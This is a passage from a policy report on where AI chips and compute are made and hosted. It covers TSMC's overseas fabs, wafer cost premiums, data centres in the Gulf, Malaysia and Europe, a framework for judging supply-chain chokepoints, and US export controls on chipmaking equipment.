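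Copying a fab also requires training staff to run it. Mynavi News' *TSMCのCEOが語ったグローバル工場展開とプロセス微細化の見通し* (2023) reports that TSMC had hired nearly 1,100 people in Arizona by October 2023 and was training them in its Taiwanese fabs. Of about 800 recruits in Japan, most had finished their training in Taiwan and returned to Japan. Neither site had yet started volume production.

Wei, TSMC's chairman, estimates in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC expanding 3nm capacity in Taiwan, U.S., Japan* (2026) that a foundry needs two to three years to build a fab and one to two more to reach mass production. Developing a new process, building capacity for it and reaching high-volume production takes five to seven years, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). A company that copies an existing process skips the development time but still has to build the fab.

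TSMC therefore starts every new process in Taiwan. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei explains that the company reserves its land there for the newest node because production engineers have to work closely with the research teams while output is rising. Fabs abroad get processes that are already stable.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced a $12 billion fab in Phoenix in May 2020. By 2022 the plan had grown to two fabs costing about $40 billion, with 4 nm production due to start in 2024 and 3 nm in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). The planned investment rose to $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026. The $265 billion covers ten fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026).

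On 4 December 2026, President Donald Trump and Wei broke ground on the fifth fab. Trump said in his speech that the investment was $365 billion, but AP's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* reports that TSMC stood by its plan to invest $265 billion and had no timeline for doing so. So far TSMC has one working fab in Arizona and is installing machines in a second.

| Arizona fab | Process | Stage in December 2026 | Production in Arizona | Same process in Taiwan |
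|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 nm | In production | Late 2024 | 2022 |
| 2 | 3 nm | Installing equipment | Third quarter of 2027 | Late 2022 |
| 3 | 2 nm and A16 | Under construction | Between 2028 and 2030 | Late 2025 (2 nm) |
| 4 | 2 nm family | Early construction | No date | Late 2025 (2 nm) |
| 5 | A14 (1.4 nm) planned | Ground broken | No date | Due in 2028 |
| 6 | A14 planned | Planned | No date | Due in 2028 |
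| 7 to 10 | 2 nm or more advanced | Announced | No date | |

The dates for the first two fabs come from IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) and NOWnews. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab* gives the range for the third and the plans for the fifth and sixth. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) confirms that TSMC plans A14 for the new southern part of the campus and that the fifth fab has no public production date.

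Sources disagree about when equipment will arrive at the third fab. In January 2026, The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027* reported that it would arrive later that year. Six months later, Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, gave September 2027, which is probably the better date because it is more recent. Chen also reported that equipment would go into the second fab in the last quarter of 2026, about nine months before that fab's production date. If the third fab took as long, it would start production around the middle of 2028.

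Arizona trails Taiwan by about two years at 4 nm, nearly five at 3 nm and perhaps two and a half at 2 nm. The gap is smaller for AI chips because they move to a new node later than phone chips do. Arizona's first Blackwell wafers came out in October 2025, roughly a year after Nvidia began shipping Blackwell chips made in Taiwan. The 3 nm process will be five years old when the second fab opens, but Nvidia's Rubin and Google's newest TPU, or their immediate predecessors, will still use it.

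Packaging is further behind. UDN's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠* reports that TSMC aims to have CoWoS capacity in Arizona by 2029. Amkor intends to finish a plant there by mid-2027 and start production in early 2028, and ASE's subsidiary SPIL has also announced one. Until packaging starts in Arizona, dies made there still go to Asia to be packaged.

The full plan would make Arizona a second centre of production. City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* puts the site's eventual share of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and beyond at around 30 per cent. No date is set for reaching that share, and it depends on how much TSMC builds in Taiwan in the meantime.

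### Grants, tax credits and tariffs

In November 2024 the US government awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises domestic chipmaking. The award was for three fabs, which TSMC then expected to cost about $65 billion. The grants equal about a tenth of that sum and 2.5 per cent of the $265 billion.

A federal tax credit is worth much more. It returns 35 cents of every qualifying dollar a company spends on a fab, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) puts the cost of building and equipping a 2 nm fab at $25 billion to $35 billion. If $20 billion of that qualified, the credit would be $7 billion, more than the whole grant for three fabs. To claim it, a company must at least technically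 begin construction by the end of 2026, which may help explain why TSMC broke ground in December on a fab with no production date.

TSMC first committed to building in Arizona two years before the CHIPS Act and five years before the tariffs that Trump credits for the decision. The Straits Times' *Trump touts TSMC investment in US chip plant to support AI boom* credits Joe Biden's subsidies instead. Neither policy explains the first commitment, but both probably influenced the size of the later ones. Under a trade agreement that Washington and Taipei announced in January 2026, a Taiwanese company building chip factories in the United States can import a quota of chips free of certain duties, with a larger quota for more capacity under construction. UDN also reports that chips sent to Taiwan for packaging would face a tariff of at least 15 per cent on their return, which gives TSMC a reason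 to package in Arizona.

TSMC gives customer demand as its first reason for building abroad. In 2023 Wei told investors that the company builds abroad only where customers need it and governments give enough support. The Tribune reports that American customers pressed TSMC to bring the second fab forward from 2028. TSMC also has limited room to expand in Taiwan. The best sites are reserved for the newest node, so extra 3 nm capacity has to compete for land, and Wei has expressed concern about whether Taiwan will have enough electricity for the company's expansion. Customer demand and scarce land explain why TSMC wants more fabs abroad, and American money and tariffs help explain why most of them are going to the United States.

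### What a dearer wafer adds to the price of an accelerator

Wafers from new fabs abroad cost more to make. In 2023, Wei attributed this to smaller fabs, higher costs throughout the supply chain, and fewer nearby suppliers. TSMC does not publish the difference for Arizona, so the calculation below assumes that a wafer costs $18,000 in Taiwan and 30 per cent more in Arizona. It also uses the earlier estimate of 48 usable dies per wafer and assumes an accelerator with two dies, like Blackwell.

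extra cost = wafer price × premium × dies per accelerator ÷ usable dies per wafer

= $18,000 × 0.30 × 2 ÷ 48 = $225

At $40,000, the low end of analysts' usual figures for a Blackwell chip, the American wafer makes the accelerator 0.6 per cent more expensive.

Better figures for two of the assumptions don't change the result much. Using Epoch AI's price of $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer raises the extra cost to $250. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona cost the company 5 to 20 per cent more.

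| Premium | Extra cost per wafer | Extra cost per accelerator | Share of $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $900 | $38 | 0.1% |
| 20% | $3,600 | $150 | 0.4% |
| 30% | $5,400 | $225 | 0.6% |

A packaging yield of 90 per cent would add about a ninth to each figure in the third column.

The same premium matters far more to TSMC. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) gives the company's gross margin as 66.4 per cent, so an average wafer that sells for $18,000 costs about $6,000 to make. If production in Arizona added $5,400 to that cost and the price stayed the same, TSMC's margin would fall to about 37 per cent. If the 30 per cent premium applied only to the $6,000 production cost, the margin would be about 56 per cent.

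TSMC's reported results suggest that its overseas fabs reduce its profit margin modestly. TSMC (2025) told investors that the Arizona fab had begun to reduce its margin, by roughly one percentage point in the second quarter of 2025. NOWnews reports that the company expects its overseas fabs to lower the margin by nearly 2 points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in later years. TSMC's quarterly revenue figures for 2026, using the midpoint of its forecast for the last quarter, add up to about $176 billion, so 2 points would be roughly $3.5 billion. That amount covers Japan as well as Arizona and includes the high costs of starting up new fabs. Chen reports that the first Arizona fab was contributing to profits by July 2026.

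The premium therefore falls mainly on TSMC, or on designers such as AMD if TSMC raises its prices, and accelerator buyers would hardly notice it. A tariff could easily cost more. Epoch AI estimates that the B200, a Blackwell chip, costs about $6,400 to produce. If customs officials valued the chip at only that amount, a 15 per cent duty would be $960, over four times the premium. Construction time and a shortage of trained staff limit American production more than cost does.

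### The Texas proposal

TSMC's next American site may be in Brazos County, Texas, where it has applied for a tax break on a $22.6 billion fab. According to Tom's Hardware, the fab would start making 2 nm or more advanced chips in 2031 at the earliest and reach full operation in 2032. By then TSMC should have been using its more advanced A14 process in Taiwan for about three years, so a Texas fab that opened with 2 nm would be at least a generation behind. The state comptroller has recommended the tax break, but the school district and the governor still have to approve it. The application does not oblige TSMC to buy the land.

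UDN quotes TSMC staff as saying that the company has to build its Arizona fabs in sequence. If American customers want more chips sooner, TSMC needs a second large site.

There is reason to doubt TSMC's claim that the local tax break is "determinative". The break is worth $354 million over 14 years, or 1.6 per cent of the investment. The federal credit could be worth $4.9 billion on the $14 billion budgeted for machinery and equipment alone, but only if TSMC meets a 2026 deadline, and its application shows construction starting in 2027. Applicants also have good reason to describe the incentive as decisive, and the comptroller's office has not verified TSMC's projections. Texas would get few guarantees in return, since the agreement would require only 35 of the 2,099 jobs TSMC projects at the site.

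TSMC evidently accepts outside investment in its fabs abroad, but it won't let another company run its manufacturing process. It has discussed using part of Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans in Texas. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk* reports Wei's condition that TSMC must run any fab it uses. Musk wants Terafab to operate its own facilities and perhaps sublet some space. TSMC already runs a fab in Japan that it owns jointly with other companies, and it will run the one it is building in Germany on the same terms.

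### Taiwan's limits on exporting its newest process

In April 2025, Taiwan's parliament passed a law that, according to Tom's Hardware, bars TSMC from taking its most advanced process abroad and requires government approval for its foreign investments. Because the ban covers only the most advanced process, TSMC can use 2 nm in Arizona once the newer A14 is in production in Taiwan.

This law's effect is hard to judge because TSMC already starts its new nodes in Taiwan for its own reasons. The law would constrain the company only if a foreign fab were ready too early. The closest case is Arizona's third fab, where TSMC might have to wait if the fab could start 2 nm production in mid-2028 but A14 slipped to 2029.

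Taiwan's government decides on overseas chip plants case by case. Tseng and Shih (2026) report in *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab* that the Ministry of Economic Affairs authorised a TSMC plant in Japan for 6 to 12 nm chips in June 2024. It approved the change to 3 nm in March 2026, when 2 nm chips were already in production in Taiwan.

The opposition Kuomintang wants stricter rules. Fakti's *Тайван пред дилема* (2026) describes its bill, which would require parliament's approval before any company could use a Taiwanese-developed advanced process abroad, and would limit the scale of production there. A Kuomintang politician who once worked as an engineer at TSMC argues that officials might otherwise give way to foreign pressure. The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, replies that if companies can't use Taiwanese technology in their foreign fabs, they may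 do the research abroad too. TSMC's planned research centre in Arizona makes his warning more plausible, but the threat is probably less immediate than he suggests, because moving the main research teams would separate them from the fabs where they perfect each new process.

### Japan and Germany

TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, has made 12 to 28 nm chips since late 2024, mainly for cars and industry. The second is due to start 3 nm production in 2028, with a capacity of 15,000 wafers a month. That is about a ninth of Epoch AI's estimate of TSMC's 3 nm output at the end of 2025. At 48 usable dies a wafer, it would be enough for 360,000 two-die accelerators a month if all of it went to AI chips, but TSMC has not said how much will.

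The fab in Dresden will make chips at 12 to 28 nm, again for cars and industry, so it will not add to the supply of frontier processors. It was due to start production in late 2027.

Germany and Japan each offered a larger share of the cost than the US did in grants. Germany promised €5 billion towards a fab that would cost just over €10 billion, and Japan offered up to about ¥1.2 trillion (some $8 billion) for the two Kumamoto fabs as TSMC first planned them. A large subsidy can attract a fab, but the node it produces depends more on what customers want. The German fab is for mature chips, which European carmakers wanted, while TSMC changed its plan for the second Kumamoto fab to 3 nm after demand for AI chips rose sharply.

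### Data centres in the Gulf, Malaysia and Europe

A data centre is much easier to reproduce than a fab. The owner of a data centre buys the same racks as everyone else. xAI put its first 100,000 GPUs into an existing building in Memphis in about four months. Apart from chips, the scarce inputs are electricity, money and permission to build, and a host country can supply all three.

Countries other than the United States and China still host only about 18 per cent of AI computing power, according to the customs-based estimate that puts 72 per cent in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The table lists some of the main sites and projects and their last announced status.

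| Site | Status | Owner or builder | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's data centres, United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Operating | Microsoft | Microsoft and its cloud customers |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | First 200 MW of 1 GW due in 2026 | G42 (UAE) | OpenAI and others |
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | Operating | DayOne (Singapore); chip owner not named | Not named |
| JUPITER, Germany | Operating since 2025 | European public bodies | Researchers |
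| Narvik, Norway | 100,000 GPUs planned by the end of 2026 | Nscale (UK) and Aker (Norway) | Microsoft |
| Campus near Paris, France | 1.4 GW planned, opening due in 2028 | MGX (UAE), Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia | Mistral and others |

The UAE has the largest plans. Stargate UAE is the first part of a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that the American and Emirati governments announced in May 2025. The UAE offers gas, nuclear and solar power, money from its sovereign funds, and a government that can approve permits quickly. It also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. In return, it hopes to get chips that it could not otherwise import.

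Those chips arrive in much smaller numbers than the plans suggest. In November 2025, Microsoft disclosed that it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE and licences for another 60,400. An A100 does about a third as much arithmetic as an H100, so the total is about 26,000 H100-equivalents. The US Commerce Department also authorised exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. If a GB300 counts as one GPU, each allocation equals about 90,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.4 per cent of all the computing power sold by the end of 2025.

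The two sets of licences also differ in who owns the chips. Microsoft owns the chips it brings to the UAE, so an American company decides who can rent them. G42 and Humain would own theirs, subject to the licence conditions.

Malaysia has more computing power in operation than these Gulf licences allow for. Epoch AI estimates that DayOne's site at Nusajaya alone has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, three times G42's allocation. The site is in Johor, the state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because it was short of land and power, and developers went to Johor, which had both and could connect to Singapore's networks. Private companies drove most of this growth. DayOne started as the international arm of GDS, a Chinese data-centre operator.

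The large AI systems already operating in Europe are smaller. JUPITER, a publicly owned supercomputer in Jülich, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips with graphics processors of the H100's generation, and serves scientists rather than a frontier laboratory. Norway has cheap hydropower and France has spare nuclear power. Emirati money would pay for the computing power at the campus near Paris, which partly reverses the pattern in the Gulf. Elsewhere in Europe, the grid is the obstacle. Data centres used over a fifth of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, and for several years from 2021 the grid operator accepted almost no new ones around Dublin.

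### Chinese companies that rent abroad

Companies in China use some of the chips in South-East Asia. In one case, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase, and went to a data centre where their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips. The drives held about 4.8 million gigabytes of training data, which would have taken over a year to send through a 1-gigabit-per-second connection. The engineers planned to take home the trained model's weights, which came to only a few hundred gigabytes.

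In this arrangement the hardware stays with its host and only files cross the border. At eight GPUs per server, the company had about 2,400 GPUs, enough for useful training but far fewer than a frontier run uses.

Larger Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-East Asian data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and operated. The Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 Blackwell GPUs to a data centre in Jakarta. An Indonesian telecoms company had bought them for a customer in Shanghai. These reports show that the practice exists but not how widespread it is, and nobody outside the companies knows what share of Malaysia's computing power Chinese tenants use.

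Customs records count the chips in Johor as Malaysian, regardless of who rents them. American rules of November 2026 require licences for many such rentals. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) reports that sending advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also requires a licence, so these rentals will probably become more expensive.

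### The Gulf conflict of 2026

In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the UAE and that another strike had damaged one in Bahrain. It advised customers to move their work to other regions. Customers with up-to-date copies elsewhere could do that quickly, but nobody can move a training cluster of tens of thousands of chips out of danger, so its tenant would have to find another of the same size.

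The attacks add to the cost of the Abu Dhabi campus because investors and insurers have to allow for air attack. They also give a developer that trains there more reason to keep copies of its data and weights abroad. The damaged sites provided ordinary cloud services, and the attacks do not show that the campus has become unworkable.

The conflict also threatened production in Taiwan. Taiwan imports liquefied natural gas for its power stations, much of it from Qatar, which is also a major source of helium for fabs. In April 2026 TSMC told investors that prices of some gases and chemicals would probably rise. It did not expect any near-term disruption, because it had several suppliers and reserve stocks, and Taiwan's government had secured gas supplies at least through May. Fabs in Arizona reduce this exposure, since the United States produces its own natural gas and helium. They offer much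 less protection against shortages of machines and materials that every TSMC fab buys from the same suppliers.

### Which arrangement explains the map

Replication explains most of where chip design is located. Engineers in Haifa, Bengaluru and California can share files in seconds, so companies put offices where the engineers are, but they still send the designs to the same Taiwanese fabs.

Processor wafer production is concentrated in Taiwan because it is hard to copy, and the exceptions are places that host TSMC's fabs. Subsidies, tariffs and customers have brought TSMC to Arizona and Kumamoto, but six years after the first announcement only one fab abroad makes wafers for frontier accelerators. Cheap labour and Taiwanese subsidies are unlikely to be the main cause of the concentration. If they were, a 35 per cent tax credit and a buyer who would barely notice the extra cost should have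 moved production much faster.

Memory and packaging follow a similar pattern, with an added reason to stay near existing plants. A packaging plant in Arizona is of little use to TSMC until there are enough wafers to fill it, and UDN reports that TSMC has timed its own plant to open after three of its new fabs. Server assembly is easy to copy and has spread to Mexico and Texas in response to tariffs and customer demands.

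A country's appeal as a host explains the data centres outside the United States and China better than its ability to copy chip production does. Almost any country with enough electricity could run a data centre, and those that have them offered power, capital or quick permits, or were next to a place that had run out of room. Appeal as a host explains less about why most data centres are in the United States. Most of the companies that buy chips by the hundred thousand are American and have built mainly at home, where they need no export licence.

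The finished model is the easiest part to move. As the Malaysian case shows, a company can train a model on chips that stay under another country's law, then carry the weights out in a suitcase. The host can stop the training by switching off the servers, but this doesn't affect any copy the company has already taken away.

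## How to test whether a concentrated step is a control point

A government's ability to control AI chips through TSMC's lead in packaging or ASML's monopoly on EUV scanners depends on whose laws apply to the company, what the company knows about its customers, and how soon an excluded buyer could find another supplier. Political scientists studied these questions in banking and on the internet before AI chips became a major concern.

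### Cutting off and watching

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that international business tends to pass through a few large intermediaries because this is cheaper, and that these hubs then become hard to avoid. A state with legal power over a hub can deny an adversary access to it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. The state can also collect information about everyone who uses the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell.

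Both uses require jurisdiction over the hub and a domestic agency that can give it orders. A state that can monitor a network can't always cut others off from it. American intelligence agencies could make internet companies hand over foreigners' data, but no US institution could order those companies to cut off another country. In finance, the United States could do both with European help. SWIFT, the cooperative that carries payment instructions between some 11,000 financial institutions, is based near Brussels, and it disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 after the European Union ordered it to. The EU had SWIFT on its territory but no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office, so it rarely used this power on its own.

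Chips differ from bank messages in ways that matter for both uses. SWIFT keeps its position because banks want to use the same network as other banks, while a leading fab relies on scale and experience, which a rival can acquire with enough time and money. A messaging service also records its traffic as part of its work, whereas a toolmaker knows who bought a machine but much less about the chips made with it. Farrell and Newman studied only finance and the internet in detail, so their theory needs some additions before it can apply to chips.

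### The six questions

1. How concentrated is the step? Oil has too many sellers for any one state to control the market, as Farrell and Newman point out.
2. How long would a replacement take? What matters is when the excluded buyer could get a usable substitute in volume, even an inferior one.
3. Can what passes through be seen and counted?
4. Whose law reaches the firm? If the suppliers are in several countries, their governments may have to act together.
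5. Can the measure separate permitted from forbidden use?
6. What does using it cost the user and its allies?

The replacement time usually matters most for denial. Oversight depends more on what the supplier can see, and it can work even where customers have alternatives. For example, a customer can switch cloud companies fairly quickly, but Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that cloud companies already record each customer's hardware and chip-hours for billing.

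Ansari describes computing power as detectable, excludable and quantifiable, but this is truer at some production steps than at others. Accelerator processors are easy to miss in a large fab's total output, but much easier to find at the packaging stage, where they take up most of the CoWoS capacity.

Separating permitted from forbidden use is harder. Ansari argues that export controls rely on officials being able to check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, detect diversion through other countries and stop excluded buyers from renting equivalent computing power. The controls themselves don't give officials these abilities. A government that can't distinguish permitted from forbidden use has to refuse whole countries or classes of customer, which also blocks harmless purchases.

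Using a control point often harms an ally. *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025), from the Dutch foreign policy institute Clingendael, warns that following American policy could restrict European firms' access to one of the world's fastest-growing chip markets. The target can also retaliate. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips. Akimitsu recounts that China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned gallium sales to the United States in 2024.

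Some governments use a control point mainly to bargain. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) includes bargaining advantage in his definition of weaponized interdependence. Washington's 2025 restriction on chip design software ended in a deal in which Beijing agreed to ease its limits on rare earth exports.

### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the suppliers' squared percentage shares. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index value. The index values in this table are Akimitsu's, from July 2026.

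| Step | Leading share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| HBM | About 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV scanners | 100% (ASML) | About 10,000 | 1 |

Akimitsu gives only the leading firm's share for HBM, but there are three suppliers, so the others must have 22 and 21 per cent to produce his result:

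57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174.

For packaging, he squares TSMC's 90 per cent share to get 8,100 and leaves out the remaining 10 per cent, because he counts only the firms his sources name. His values are therefore minimums, but the packaging index would rise only to 8,200 even if one firm held all of that 10 per cent.

The index does not show how hard a supplier is to replace. Gallium scores 9,804, nearly as high as EUV scanners. But Akimitsu notes that refineries outside China already process about a third of the world's alumina, which contains gallium, and could recover the metal by adding equipment. No idle plants outside ASML's supply chain could start making EUV scanners in the same way.

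The index can also change very little when the most important new supplier enters the market. If a fourth HBM maker took 2 per cent of the market evenly from the other three, the index would fall only from 4,174 to about 4,050. If that maker were CXMT and it sold everything to Huawei, the effect on export controls would be much larger than the change in the index suggests.

### Firms, countries and dates

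Counting companies is a common error, because the law works by country. Design software looks only moderately concentrated by firm, but Lin gives the United States 96 per cent of the market, which adds more than 9,200 to a concentration index calculated by country. The third-largest supplier has a German owner, but CSIS's *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain* describes it as based in the United States, and the American letters of May 2025 covered it along with the two larger suppliers. Akimitsu finds an even larger gap among developers of frontier models, whose index is around 500 by company and over 5,000 by country.

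Country totals can mislead too. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025) puts China's share of wafer fabrication at 24 per cent and its share of assembly and testing at 30 per cent. These figures cover chips of every kind, so they are weak evidence of who can make a frontier accelerator.

Market shares may also change. By Counterpoint's figures, the HBM index fell from 4,762 in the second quarter of 2025 to about 3,910 a year later, as Samsung took sales from SK Hynix. The shift made little difference to Chinese buyers because American controls applied to all three suppliers, and a Chinese supplier would help them far more.

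Measures that take years to introduce work only if the concentration lasts. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in compute meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A government that relied on such meters would need the supply chain to stay concentrated for at least five and a half years, and perhaps eight.

### EUV scanners

EUV scanners pass most of the test. ASML is the only seller, and a rival would need its own light source and mirrors as well as a scanner. The machines are easy to count because ASML sells only a few dozen a year, each about the size of a bus and costing about $150 million. Dutch law covers their export, and ASML's light-source plant in San Diego gives the US government some influence too.

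Permitted and forbidden uses of EUV scanners are harder to separate, because a scanner that prints accelerators can also print phone processors or ordinary memory, and its buyer decides which. The Dutch government therefore licenses no EUV exports to China. ASML loses sales as a result, and Clingendael reports an argument that looser controls on chipmaking equipment would help the company gain market share in China and relieve pressure from state-backed competitors.

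The index of 10,000 also overstates the control this step offers, because it covers only one type of machine. SMIC has made 7 nm chips with immersion scanners, the most capable of the older deep ultraviolet machines. By Lin's figures, ASML has 91 per cent of the immersion market and Nikon has 9 per cent, which gives an index of 8,362. That is still very high, but a government that wanted to stop SMIC from buying immersion scanners would need help from both Japan and the Netherlands.

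### Wafer bonders

A wafer bonder aligns two wafers and joins them face to face. By Lin's figures, from around 2021, EV Group of Austria had 83 per cent of the market for bonding and aligning tools, and SUSS MicroTec of Germany had 13 per cent. The resulting index is about 7,060, well above that for HBM.

Analysts disagree about how much this matters. Lin thinks these tools deserve a second look, though she notes that people often see them as less strategic than lithography and that they were not prominent in early American controls. SemiAnalysis' *Austria’s Silent Monopolies On Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing* argues that Austria could halt production of advanced processors, memory and image sensors. It says a replacement would take considerable time but doesn't estimate how long. It also names a different runner-up, Tokyo Electron of Japan, with 17 per cent to EV Group's 82. The index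 is almost the same either way, but the runner-up determines whether Austria would need Germany's cooperation or Japan's.

Bonders look weaker as a control point on the other questions. EV Group's machines are already in Chinese factories, including those of the memory maker YMTC. Evertiq's *EV Group ships 300-mm wafer bonding system* describes an early sale to a large Chinese foundry for advanced packaging. A ban would block new machines and perhaps spare parts, but it would not remove the machines already there. DIResearch's *Global Wafer Bonding Equipment Competitive Landscape Professional Research Report 2025* (2025) also lists Chinese makers, including Shanghai Micro Electronics, but a listing in a market report is weak evidence that a company can match EV Group's precision.

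Permitted and forbidden uses are especially hard to separate. The machine sold to the Chinese foundry came from EV Group's Gemini line, and the company markets a newer Gemini system to makers of miniature sensors. Most makers of phone camera sensors also use EV Group's bonders. A broad ban would therefore affect many products unrelated to AI.

The bonder market was worth about $360 million in 2025, according to DIResearch, or little more than the price of two EUV scanners. The direct cost of a ban would be small for Europe but large for EV Group, which has called China an important market. Washington could pressure the company through its subsidiary in Arizona (EV Group, 2025), but Austria would still have the most direct authority over machines exported from there.

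Bonders are therefore a poor control point for today's accelerators, despite EV Group's large share. They could become more important. SemiAnalysis expects processes with backside power, such as TSMC's A16, to rely heavily on EV Group's machines. EV Group also promotes its tools for building HBM stacks.

Austria may have a better candidate in IMS Nanofabrication, which makes the machines that write patterns onto photomasks. According to SemiAnalysis, these machines write over 98 per cent of the masks used in EUV production. A fab cannot print a new EUV design without masks, so IMS is much more directly linked to frontier chips. Intel bought IMS, so the US government also has more influence over it than over EV Group. But SemiAnalysis's figures are several years old, and a Japanese rival, NuFlare, was already entering the market when they were published.

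### A first pass over the chain

The answers in this table are provisional, and the replacement times are rough judgements. The table leaves out the questions about separating uses and about cost because those answers depend on which measure a government chooses. The index for accelerator design uses the five largest designers' shares of computing power sold in late 2025.

| Layer | Concentration | Time to replace | Seen and counted? | Whose law reaches it |
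|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | About 4,800 | Huawei already sells a weaker substitute | Mostly, from foundry orders and sales | US |
| Design software | 2,030 by firm, over 9,200 by country | Probably years for the full set of tools | Licences yes, illegal copies no | US; Germany through one owner |
| EUV scanners | About 10,000 | Probably many years | Yes, a few dozen sales a year | Netherlands; US through parts |
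| Frontier processor wafers | TSMC supplies all four big American designers | Five to seven years for a new process and volume production | By the foundry, though front companies can deceive it | Taiwan; US through tools and software |
| HBM | 4,174 | A few years; CXMT is starting with low yields | Yes, from makers' records | South Korea, US, Japan, Taiwan |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | Perhaps one to three years for a new chip design | Yes, and most of the work is for AI | Taiwan |
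| Wafer bonders | About 7,000 | Disputed | Sales yes, use poorly | Austria; Germany or Japan for the main rival |
| Large data centres | 1,410 for cloud services | Months for a building, if chips and power are available | Large sites yes, their use much less | Host country; US for American owners |

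## Controlling the means of making chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted, one after another, the machines, memory and foundry services a Chinese company would need to make frontier accelerators. The Netherlands and Japan require licences to export their own chipmaking machines. Most of these rules block access, though the newest also require foundries to learn more about their customers.

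### Licences for machines

BIS's October 2022 rules require a licence to send listed chipmaking machines to China. They also cover ordinary American parts if the seller knows the parts are going to a Chinese fab that makes logic chips at 16 nm or below, or comparably advanced memory. American engineers need a licence to help such a fab. Officials review most applications with a presumption of denial, so the requirement is almost a ban.

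Restricting American machines alone would have left Chinese fabs free to buy ASML's scanners and Tokyo Electron's coating machines. The Dutch government had already blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV scanner to China in 2019, under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). In 2023, the Netherlands began requiring export licenses for the most capable deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, and Japan did the same for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. BIS added more machines to its own list that October, apparently to match the Dutch and Japanese restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

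The export control lists still differ. Epoch AI finds that US rules control Lam Research's machines for etching the holes that connect stacked dies, but not Tokyo Electron's, so a Chinese fab that can't buy from Lam may be able to buy from Tokyo Electron. Most bonding machines are also uncontrolled. Besi, a Dutch company that makes machines for bonding dies to wafers, made 45 per cent of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 per cent in the first half of the year.

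Chinese fabs also bought as many of the permitted DUV scanners as they could. Their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. By one estimate, Chinese fabs have 340 or more DUV machines, over twice as many as in late 2023. SMIC uses some of them to make Huawei's accelerators, printing each fine layer in several exposures because one exposure can't produce lines close enough together.

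### How American law reaches foreign goods

US export law ordinarily covers goods that leave the United States or contain a certain share of American parts. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that the foreign direct product rule can extend the law even to foreign-made products with no American content, if they are the direct product of American technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment is American. Advanced fabs everywhere use machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so the rule can reach practically any advanced chip.

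The rule has several versions, each with a product test and a destination or customer test. Suppose TSMC makes a processor for Huawei. TSMC etches the wafer with American machines, which meets the product test. Huawei is on the Entity List, the US list of organisations that need a licence to receive certain goods, which meets the customer test. TSMC therefore needs an American licence to send the chip from Taiwan to China. It stopped taking Huawei's orders in 2020, when Washington first used the rule this way.

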